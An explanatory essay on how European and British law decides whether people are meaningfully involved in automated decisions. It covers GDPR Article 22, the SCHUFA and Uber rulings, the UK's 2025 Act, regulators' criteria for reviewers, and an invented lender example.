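# Yes-or-no tests and graded degrees of human involvement in automated decisions

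## Human involvement in automated decisions and two ways to define it

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which software produces either the outcome or a score, ranking or recommendation used to reach it. Banks use such software to judge loan applications, employers to sort job applicants, and public authorities to calculate benefits. Sometimes the output takes effect by itself. In other cases, a person makes the decision after seeing the output, as when a bank employee reads a computer's assessment of a customer's credit and then decides whether to lend, an example noted by Zuiderveen Borgesius in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018).

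Human involvement is whatever part a person plays in a decision before it takes effect. Many laws impose special duties on organisations whose decisions involve people too little, so lawmakers have to decide how much involvement is enough. They can use a yes-or-no test, which determines whether a set of legal duties applies to a decision. The threshold is the degree of human involvement at which the answer changes. Alternatively, they can use a graded scale, which varies the duties across several degrees of involvement or along a continuum. The best-known yes-or-no test is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing".

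### Why laws single out decisions without a person

When the European Commission proposed an EU rule in 1990, it mainly argued that people should have a chance to be heard. Powerful institutions kept extensive profiles of individuals, and the Commission wrote that a person would lose the capacity to influence decisions made solely on the basis of their "data shadow". For example, a loan applicant can tell a loan officer that a long hospital stay caused last year's missed payments, but a scoring program may have no field for that explanation. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, regards this loss of influence as the central concern behind the rule. In a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave suggests that the idea of being heard arguably goes back to much older rules of due process and natural justice in administrative and criminal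 law.

Accountability came up even earlier. According to Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, a history of the rule, French legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". In 1992 the Commission raised a similar concern. It argued that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result because it looks objective and beyond dispute, and so abdicate responsibility. This is now called automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A rule confined to decisions with no human involvement does not cover it, because the person the Commission described is present and nominally in charge. The mismatch between the reason for the European rule and its wording has therefore existed from the start.

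Error is a more obvious worry. Bygrave imagined a bank's automatic loan assessment that leaves out facts about the applicant's life. The applicant is pleased with the offer, but the missing facts would have earned a larger loan on better terms. A design fault can also affect every case at once. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) recounts how the British Home Office suspended a system for sorting visa applications after critics accused it of entrenched racism because it treated nationality as a risk factor. But error is an uncertain reason to require a person. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school whose selection program, in the 1980s, discriminated against women and applicants with an immigrant background, which it had learnt from the choices of the school's own staff. The French legislators also accepted that human decisions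 might be "fallible". If the aim is fewer mistakes, a person helps only by catching more than he or she adds, and it takes evidence to establish whether that happens.

The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy. Bygrave argued that being judged by a machine may in some circumstances be an insult in itself. On that view, a refusal can wrong an applicant even if the scoring system makes no errors.

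### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule originated in a scandal that began when a news report revealed that the French government planned to combine all the data it held on its citizens under a unique identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The discussions that followed led to the data protection law of January 1978. Automated decisions were a side issue, and a rather futuristic one. Djeffal shows that the legislators had few actual systems in mind and were reacting partly to reports of "crime coefficients" in the United States.

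The government's 1976 draft would have stopped courts and public authorities from judging human behaviour solely on the basis of automated processing. Parliament widened this ban in the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Article 2 barred administrative and private decisions that assessed someone's behaviour from resting solely on an automated profile of that person. It also barred courts from basing such decisions on an automated profile, even alongside other material. Article 3 gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results an organisation invoked against them, even if the decision did not rest solely on that processing.

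So the earliest law already had more than one threshold, and which one applied depended on who was deciding and what was at stake for the individual. The law banned companies and public offices from basing a decision solely on the profile, but it gave people a right to an explanation whenever somebody had used the result.

The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty did not cover automated decisions, and Bygrave counted fewer than a handful of states with comparable provisions before the EU acted. The Commission's 1990 proposal kept close to the French wording on administrative and private decisions, and the European Parliament then added exceptions. The resulting rule, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, gave people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the decisions had legal or significant effects and the processing was meant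 to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Organisations could still automate decisions on entering into or performing a contract, or where a law authorised it, in both cases on conditions meant to protect the individual. The Directive did not include the special French rule for courts, though Djeffal found that rule still present in the laws of Morocco and Senegal.

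The GDPR replaced the Directive and has applied since May 2018. During drafting, the European Parliament proposed a broader rule. Its 2014 version provided that profiling with legal or similarly significant effects must not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and must include human assessment. The final Article 22 dropped "or predominantly". Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the United Kingdom replaced its own copy in February 2026, as Rijo reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026).

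### One lender in four versions

The differences are easier to see with an invented lender, whose software scores loan applications and marks 1,000 of them as refusals each month. The versions of this example differ in what happens next.

- **Version A.** The software refuses and nobody looks.
- **Version B.** A clerk confirms each refusal in ten seconds and changes two of them.
- **Version C.** An officer reads the 150 borderline files and confirms the other 850 in bulk.
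- **Version D.** An officer spends twenty minutes on each file, with the score as one paper among several.

Version B takes a clerk less than three hours a month, while Version D takes about 333 hours, roughly the full working time of two officers. Version B's override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from what the system produced, is 0.2 per cent. That rate alone proves little, because the software may have been right 998 times or the clerk may not have been reading.

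Version A raises every concern behind the rule, while version D raises few of them if the officer is competent and the applicant has had a chance to put a case. The versions in between are harder to judge. In version B, a person formally issues the refusal, but nobody can weigh an applicant's circumstances or take real responsibility for the result in ten seconds. Zuiderveen Borgesius found that fully and partly automated decisions carry similar risks of discrimination, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to minimize their own responsibility. Much real practice also falls between versions A and D. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) examines public decisions on migration, asylum and mobility. Palmiotto argues that legal definitions fail to capture the variety of systems used in these decisions, because the systems assist human decision-makers rather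 than replace them.

The four versions differ only in human involvement, meaning what somebody does before the refusal takes effect. A lender can also involve people at other points. In human intervention on request, a person reviews an automated decision after it is made, if the person affected asks. The GDPR includes this among the safeguards, which are the duties that apply to a solely automated decision, such as informing people, hearing them and letting them challenge the result. Levitina distinguishes the two kinds of review by timing. A review before the final decision can keep that decision outside Article 22, whereas a review on request follows a decision that the article permits as an exception. Even if the lender in version A offered an excellent review on request, it would help only the applicants who knew about it and asked.

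Human oversight is broader than either. It means monitoring a system and correcting or stopping it, and it need not include deciding each case. An engineer who checks version A's refusal rates every week and can switch the software off exercises human oversight without opening a single file. In its slides, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority for the EU's own institutions, likewise describes oversight in terms of an operator's active role in monitoring. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires this kind of oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and the overseers must have competence, training and authority.

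These roles are easy to confuse. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of an EDPS paper, lists as a myth the belief that human supervision means a decision is not automated. Lawyers also add to the confusion because they often use "human intervention" for both a review before the decision and one on request.

### Where a threshold falls and what a scale would change

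A yes-or-no test has to classify each of the lender's refusals as solely automated or not. Version A plainly is, and version D, on the facts given, is not. Version B depends on how one reads "solely". Bygrave pointed out that the word, taken literally, would cover almost nothing, since people write the programs. "Solely" must therefore be relative, and it fits a case in which nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes the formal decision. The Dutch data protection authority uses a similar reading in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), where "solely" means without meaningful human intervention. In this sense, a solely automated decision is one that the law treats as made without meaningful human involvement, even if someone clicked a button. Version B then looks like token review, or rubber-stamping, in which a person approves an automated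 output without really considering it.

Version C raises the separate question of what counts as the decision. If each refusal counts separately, 850 applicants have received a solely automated decision and 150 have not, even though the same officer handled them all in the same month. If the lender's procedure counts as a whole, the officer's careful reading of 150 files might make all 1,000 refusals count as involving a human. The reasons for the rule favour looking at each refusal, since an officer's attention to one applicant's file does not give another applicant a hearing.

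A yes-or-no test can be more or less strict, depending on where it sets the threshold. The Parliament's "solely or predominantly" test would very probably have covered version B and most of version C. The French rule for courts, also a yes-or-no test, would cover version D as well if applied to lenders, because the officer in that version still uses the score.

A graded scale would instead attach different duties to different versions. For version A, a law might require notice, reasons, a hearing and a fresh decision on request. For version C, it might require notice and an explanation of the score, and for version D, a line in the refusal letter disclosing that the officer had a score on file. Version B would no longer have to be classed as either a machine's decision or a human one. But somebody would have to place each practice on the scale, and a lender could dispute any of the three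 boundaries between its four steps.

### Scope and intensity

The phrase "how much human involvement" covers two questions, one about scope (when the protections apply) and one about intensity (how much oversight the organisation must provide once they apply). The answers need not take the same form. Lawmakers can set the scope with a yes-or-no test and let the intensity vary, or they can bring every automated decision within scope and require the same review for all of them.

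The EDPS (2026) checklist varies the intensity of oversight, recommending that it be proportionate to the risk to individuals and society. Processing likely to create a high risk calls for formal, robust and fail-safe procedures, while lighter ones may be enough for the rest. This does not support a graded scale of the kind defined above, because the duties vary with risk rather than with the degree of human involvement. The lender's four versions refuse the same loans to the same sort of people, so risk does not distinguish them. A sliding standard of oversight also does not settle which decisions should trigger the safeguards.

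The confusion arises easily under the GDPR because the word "meaningful" is used for human review both before and after a decision. The European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and Levitina reads that standard as equally relevant to review before a decision and to review on request. The standard determines whether Article 22 applies when review comes before the decision, and whether the lender has honoured a right under that article when review comes afterwards. If the clerk's ten-second review in version B is not meaningful, the lender has been making solely automated decisions and needs a legal ground for them. If an appeal officer in version A spends only ten seconds on a complaint, Article 22 clearly applied already, and the lender has breached one of its safeguards.

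When a decision falls outside Article 22, the lender must still follow the general principles of the GDPR, which cover the personal data in version D as they cover any partly automated processing. But the applicant loses the safeguards tied to a solely automated decision, including the right to demand that a person review it. The officer in version D may be careless or badly trained, and may spend the twenty minutes defending the score, yet the file can still count as a human decision on a test of scope alone.

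## The yes-or-no test in European and British law

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against certain automated decisions. Its one-sentence test has three conditions, all of which must be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The test applies with or without profiling, which means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or ability to repay a debt.

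### Decisions and their effects

The GDPR does not define "decision". *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), a survey of more than 70 rulings and regulators' documents, described it as a resolution about a person that is formal enough to be distinguished from the steps that prepare or support it. A bank's refusal letter easily fits that description, but a credit score looks more like a preparatory step. In 2023 the EU's highest court had to decide whether a credit score could still be a decision.

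The main guide to the condition about effects is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted jointly and revised in February 2018. Their examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying someone housing benefit and refusing entry to a country. Decisions about credit, jobs or university places can be similarly significant. Most targeted advertising does not meet the condition, but the authorities thought that repeated adverts for high-interest loans might if they were aimed at someone already in financial difficulty. They admitted that it was hard to be precise about the threshold, so the test involves a question of degree even before human involvement is considered.

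The lender from the earlier example could hardly dispute either condition, because the GDPR's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical case. Whether Article 22 covers the lender's refusals therefore depends mostly on the word "solely".

### What follows from a yes

If a decision meets all three conditions, the organisation may not take it unless an exception applies. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), a minority of scholars used to read the article as a right that people had to invoke. On that reading, the lender in version A could have kept refusing applicants by software until one of them objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ended the dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains.

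There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The data protection authorities read "necessary" strictly, so a lender cannot rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would also be effective. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to make a shortlist. The lender in version A has a weaker case because two full-time officers could read all 1,000 of its refusals.

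An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same protections. Article 22 also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The organisation must tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

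In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited that last duty, ruling that people could demand an explanation of the logic only for solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, argues that the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading, and that the Austrian data protection authority had adopted one in 2020. Metikoš's practical objection is that people have just as much reason to want an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. On the Amsterdam reading, applicants in version A can demand an explanation of how the score works, but those in version D cannot, even if the same software scored them all.

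### What still applies after a no

The GDPR's general principles still apply to processing that falls outside Article 22, and the CJEU repeated in 2023 that all processing of personal data must also have one of the legal grounds listed in Article 6. In January 2021 the Spanish data protection authority found that Caixabank's customer profiling fell outside Article 22 because employees used their own judgement when they set prices and granted credit. It still fined the bank €6 million, as Mike reports, for telling customers too little about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe French and Swedish cases about facial recognition in schools. Those cases never reached Article 22 because the schools had no legal ground for the processing.

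When a decision falls outside Article 22, a refused applicant loses the right to human review and may also get no explanation of the logic. The authorities' guidelines describe giving an explanation in these cases as good practice, which a lender may decline to follow.

In Britain, public law adds a duty separate from data protection law. In the *Tameside* case, reported in 1977, the House of Lords held that a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. The duty covers advice from software as well as from colleagues. A housing officer who accepts a computer's recommendation without finding out that the program ignores medical needs may have failed to make a proper inquiry, even after spending long enough on the file for the decision to count as human. But courts let officials decide how far to inquire unless no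 reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient, and private lenders do not owe this duty.

### How regulators read "solely"

Taken literally, "solely" in the authorities' guidelines means that no human is involved in the decision process. The guidelines add that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply computer-generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should be able to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the guidelines' example of a case outside the article, the software in effect recommends a decision, and a person reviews the recommendation and considers other factors before deciding.

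Many real reviewers fall between those examples. They have the power to disagree and they look at the file, but they almost never depart from the recommendation. The guidelines offer a procedure for such cases more than an answer. When an organisation assesses the risks of its processing, it should record the "degree" of human involvement and the stage at which it occurs. That degree must then be converted into a yes or a no under the law.

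In a May 2021 case, the Portuguese data protection authority went further than the guidelines. A university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely each was to be cheating. The university argued that no automated decision took place because professors would decide whether to investigate. The authority disagreed because the professors had no guidance on what the scores meant and no criteria for acting on them, which it thought could lead them to approve the system's results routinely. The university had only proposed the software, so the authority had no professors' decisions to examine and was predicting token review from the design of the process.

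Mike concludes that a reviewer who lacks either the criteria or the authority to depart from the output is equivalent to no reviewer, which is a fair extension of the Portuguese decision. Mike's further claim that the CJEU later confirmed this goes too far, because the CJEU never examined what a reviewer needs to know or be able to do.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did examine actual reviewers. On 4 April 2023 it gave three rulings on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, ending their contracts and their income from the app.

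According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber described a two-step process. Software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees from a risk team then made the decision. On paper, the employees could clear a driver, and internal protocols instructed them to analyse other facts and circumstances before they confirmed the fraud or ruled it out.

This was not enough for three of the drivers. The court found that the human part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in TaxiPoint's trade press report *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The risk team worked remotely in Krakow, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its members had or how they influenced the outcome. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had given these drivers a chance to respond. WageIndicator's case summary *April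 2023* (2023) adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

Uber had held a personal interview with the remaining driver before the deactivation. The court thought this made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

The court found that Uber had failed to show what the Krakow employees did, not that they never read the files. An organisation with the same process and better records might therefore have won. Uber maintained that the reviews were meaningful and said that the lower court had accepted this. The weight given to the interview is also open to question, because an employee can listen to the driver and then do what the software recommends. Still, an interview is a sensible sign to look for, because the European Commission's main argument for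 the rule in 1990 was that people should be able to influence decisions about them. Uber was later fined nearly €825 million over deactivations for suspected fraud, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

The other two rulings concerned access to data. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists several more processes that the court treated as automated decisions across the three cases: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring the probability that they were committing fraud.

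### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks and other businesses a score for the probability that somebody will repay a debt. A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

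On 7 December 2023, the CJEU addressed each condition in turn. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The calculation was plainly automated. On effects, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that banks drew "strongly" on the score and that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

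The CJEU was also worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic. The applicant might have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally would not know that logic.

The CJEU placed the decision at the earlier stage when the score was produced, before any bank employee was involved, rather than asking whether an employee's involvement kept the refusal from being solely automated. It then treated the banks' reliance on the score as evidence of how seriously the score affected people. An employee who defers to the score therefore helps to bring it inside Article 22.

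The SCHUFA ruling also makes a yes-or-no test depend on a question of degree, namely how strongly a lender draws on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score closely resembles the facts in SCHUFA. Nobody can be sure about a bank that buys the same score and refuses 60, because the CJEU set no percentage and did not define "strongly". The agency performs the same calculation for both banks, yet it may be making a decision in one case and supplying information in the other, depending on conduct that it does not control and may not know about. Refusal rates are also an imperfect guide, because a careful bank might refuse 98 of 100 after checking each file and agreeing with the score.

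The ruling's reach is uncertain. Mike takes it to cover any algorithmic assessment that significantly shapes a later outcome, but the CJEU tied its argument about circumvention to situations with three parties. Part of that argument does not apply when a lender calculates its own scores, because the lender then has the information an applicant would ask for.

Austrian courts soon had to apply the ruling to a public body. The Austrian employment service had developed AMAS, a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Counsellors were to take the result into account when deciding what support to offer. Mike's analysis draws on this case, among others. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that the final decision lay with the counsellor. Two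 weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. The counsellor's final say no longer settled the matter, and the lower court had to establish how far the calculated chances determined what counsellors did.

### One case, one stage or a whole process

SCHUFA and AMAS both depended on which stage of a process a court treats as the decision. Binns and Veale examine this problem for multi-stage profiling in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). According to Mike's summary, they show that it can be unclear which stage counts as the decision, and whether to judge its significance by each outcome or by the cumulative effect. Looking only at the last stage can hide earlier automated stages that have already settled the result.

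Suppose 10,000 people apply for a job, software rejects 9,900, and a panel carefully interviews the other 100. People made the decision if the unit is the whole recruitment, but software alone rejected 99 per cent of the applicants if the unit is the first stage. The authorities' guidelines use the stage as the unit. In their example of an employer with too many applications, the automatic sift counts as automated decision-making that needs an exception, although people presumably choose among those who remain. That is the better view, as it is for the lender's unread files in version C.

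A small unit makes it easier to show that nobody was involved, but it can make it harder to show that the effects are serious. Uber's software sets a price for every ride, and a single fare has little effect on a driver. The Amsterdam court therefore considered the pricing system "taken as a whole", as a series of "successive decisions" that together determine what a driver can earn. If it had judged each fare separately, the condition about effects would probably not have been met.

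Mike wants courts to consider automated steps together wherever their combined effect on credit, work or public benefits is substantial, and presents the national cases as a consistent response across the EU. The courts and authorities in these cases all disliked processes that were split into harmless-looking pieces. But "consistent" overstates their agreement, because the Amsterdam court and the Austrian authority disagreed on whether the right to an explanation extends beyond solely automated decisions. A court could also reasonably assess the effects of the whole process while examining human involvement separately in each person's case. The text of Article 22 neither requires nor rules out this approach.

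### The British version since 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced the United Kingdom's copy of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22C on 5 February 2026. Article 22A classes a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This puts into statute a test that the EU authorities had reached by interpretation.

Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must also consider, among other factors, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The definition therefore includes a question of degree. Parliament did not say how much profiling is too much or how to weigh it against a reviewer's efforts, although ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A decision reached mostly through profiling could presumably still count as having meaningful human involvement if the reviewer had examined it thoroughly. British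 courts need not follow SCHUFA on scores bought from an agency, because EU judgments given after 2020 do not bind them.

The bigger change is to what happens when the answer is yes. In the EU, a solely automated decision with serious effects is forbidden unless an exception applies. In Britain, Article 22B keeps a similar ban only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, or that rely on a new legal ground called recognised legitimate interests. An organisation may take any other significant decision by software alone if it has the safeguards in Article 22C. It must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender that admits its reviewers are a formality therefore has to set up an appeals process, while an EU lender that admits the same may have to stop making decisions this way.

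The same Act contains two other versions of the test. For the police and other law enforcement bodies, the definition is nearly the same, but the effects must be adverse. These bodies can also set aside the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the test is whether the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The opportunity is enough, even if no one makes real use of it. The clerk in version B has this opportunity, so the same ten-second check could fail the test for a bank and pass it for an intelligence service.

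### The four lenders under both laws

The table assumes that the lender calculates its own scores, uses no sensitive data and falls under the ordinary rules for businesses.

| Version | Solely automated? | Result in the EU | Result in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: software refuses alone | Yes | Forbidden unless an exception applies; safeguards required | Allowed with safeguards |
| B: ten-second confirmation | Very probably | As for A | As for A |
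| C: 150 files read, 850 confirmed in bulk | Yes for the 850, if each refusal counts separately | As for A for the 850; general duties for the 150 | As for A for the 850; general duties for the 150 |
| D: twenty minutes on each file | No, on the facts given | General duties only | General duties only |

In version B, the lender's best evidence is the two refusals that the clerk changed, since they show that the clerk is allowed to disagree. But Uber's reviewers formally had that power too. The clerk cannot consider all the relevant data in ten seconds, and nobody hears from the applicant. If the lender telephoned applicants before refusing them, it could cite the fourth driver's case, in which an interview helped Uber. But the calls would take far longer than ten seconds, so the process would no longer be version B.

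Version C depends on whether the test applies to each refusal or to the month's refusals as a whole. Under the guidelines, the test is whether someone with authority considered the data behind the particular decision, and nobody did so for 850 applicants. In Britain, the extent of profiling also counts against the lender, because the score alone decided those cases. The lender might argue that its officer supervises the entire month's refusals and concentrates on the files where judgement matters. That is a reasonable way to manage work, and the officer may well prevent more mistakes in those files than by skimming everything, but it does not help the lender under the guidelines.

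Version D could involve an automated decision if the lender bought its score from an agency. Suppose the officer spends twenty minutes on each file and refuses 980 of the 1,000 applicants with low scores. The officer's refusals are still human decisions, but an applicant in the EU could argue that the agency has made an automated decision of its own, because a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, as it did in SCHUFA. The lender would reply that its officer agrees with the score but does not depend on it. An applicant who won would have rights under Article 22 against the agency, but none against the lender that refused the loan.

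## What makes human involvement meaningful

In version D, the refusals fell outside Article 22 because the officer spent twenty minutes on each file. But neither the GDPR nor the British Act specifies what an officer must be able to do in that time for the involvement to count as meaningful. The EU authorities' guidelines mention authority, competence and attention to the relevant data. Several regulators have since published longer lists.

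### Four official lists

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), groups what a reviewer needs under four headings: the power to change the outcome; suitable training; independence and diligence; and the practical means to do the job, including information, tools and time.

The Dutch authority's consultation version of its list, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, was longer, with 17 components, including the reviewer's discretion, workload and authority, the design of the interface, and testing. The final version came out on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, and it requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the software's inputs. Digital Government's notice *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*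 (2025) gives the same broad groups as the consultation version: people, technology, design, process and governance.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, sets out five criteria for meaningful human involvement in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO published it as a draft on 31 March 2026 and still labelled it a draft in June. The reviewer should assess the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system, and take account of the relevant data. The ICO expects this for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

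The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) focuses on the stage when a person can still intervene before an output takes effect, and offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS adopts four "necessary conditions" from research by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, relevant information, agency, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risks while considering the people affected.

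| Ingredient | AEPD | Dutch consultation version | ICO draft | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as means and agency |
| Competence | Yes, as training | Yes | Yes | Yes, for specialised decisions |
| Information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to review | Yes, for each decision | Yes, as workload | Not among the five criteria | Yes |
| Independence from the output | Yes | Yes, under automation bias | Not among the five criteria | Partly, through agency and intentions |
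| Review before the decision takes effect | Yes | Yes, as timing | Yes | Yes |

The ICO does not list time, but its criteria may imply it, because a reviewer with no time cannot take account of the data. The criteria cover independence less clearly, since a trained reviewer with full authority could look at all the data and still defer to the score out of habit. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, although it also requires overseers to have support, according to *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026).

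### Present, absent or a matter of degree

Whether a review came before the decision took effect is usually a yes-or-no question. The AEPD gives the example of a passenger about to board a flight. If the software refuses boarding and the reviewer needs an hour, the plane may leave first, in which case the reviewer's other qualities don't matter.

Legal authority also looks like something a reviewer either has or lacks. The AEPD describes a prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision and can change neither that decision nor the computer's prediction of reoffending in the file. Practical authority varies more. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The AEPD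 also warns against limiting how many decisions a reviewer may dispute. If an employer allows ten overrides a month, a reviewer has full authority until the ten are used and then cannot override any decision for the rest of the month.

A reviewer's competence comes in degrees and depends on the system as well as the person. The Dutch authority thinks organisations can generally arrange meaningful review of software that follows a fixed decision tree. It expects more difficulty with machine learning, where a computer determines the exact link between input and output. A loan officer might therefore be competent to check one scoring program but not its replacement. The EDPS recommends that reviewers' training include examples of the system's failures, which is more specific than asking for "suitable" qualifications.

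The regulators differ on what information a reviewer needs. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. In a similar example from the Dutch authority, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A manager who sees only the clocking-in data could confirm that the software counted correctly without learning about the appointment. The Dutch standard is better on this point, because a reviewer who has nothing to add to the software's data can do little more than repeat its assessment. However, the Dutch authority acknowledges that asking people for more information can intrude on their privacy or worry them.

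Time is the easiest part of meaningful involvement to measure. The AEPD gives the example of an employee who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. In an eight-hour day, that means about 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD considers generally unfeasible. But the time needed depends on the task. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. The useful measure is therefore the time available as a share of the time needed, which someone has to estimate.

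Independence is the hardest element to observe, because both an employer's pressure and a reviewer's own deference can reduce it. In a Dutch example, an insurance intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Employees faced similar pressure in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. According to the EDPS, they in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but management put volume before accuracy and many processed notices without proper review.

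### The Joint Committee's independent reviewer

Independence is central to the standard that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, set out in its inquiry report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) summarises the committee as wanting a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This addition is sensible, because the Polish advisers could have reached an independent view and still been forbidden by a manager to use it.

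A strict reading of the committee's standard could exclude even the officer in version D, who has the score among the papers and may be influenced by it. But the word "simply" leaves room for a reviewer who considers the score and also has other reasons for the decision. A lender that wanted to be safer could hide the score until the officer had recorded a first opinion. The EDPS describes this practice in radiology, where some clinicians make an initial judgement before they see the system's recommendation, so the recommendation cannot influence that judgement. However, the lender would then pay for a complete human assessment of every file, which removes much of the reason for buying the software.

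The committee's published summary contains no separate recommendation on partly automated decisions. In the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee asks for clearer law and stronger UK GDPR rules against the misuse of automated decision-making. Another of its proposals would cover partly automated decisions, however. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that organisations using AI systems with significant effects on people would have to disclose the use and explain it fully and comprehensibly. This duty depends on the system's effects, so it would help applicants in version D as much as those in version A, provided that the lender's software counts as AI.

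These are only recommendations. The government's response was due by 14 November 2026, but Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that it had not appeared.

### Combining the ingredients

A list of ingredients leaves open how to treat a reviewer who is strong in most of them and weak in one. Suppose we score two reviewers from 0 to 1 on each of five ingredients, leaving out timing because both review the file before the decision takes effect.

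| | Authority | Competence | Information | Independence | Time | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Reviewer 1 might be an experienced officer who has two minutes for a file that needs twenty. Reviewer 2 has twelve minutes and moderate training, and needs a manager's approval for some overrides. Reviewer 1 is more meaningfully involved if we average each reviewer's scores, but Reviewer 2 is more meaningfully involved under a weakest-ingredient rule, which counts only the lowest score.

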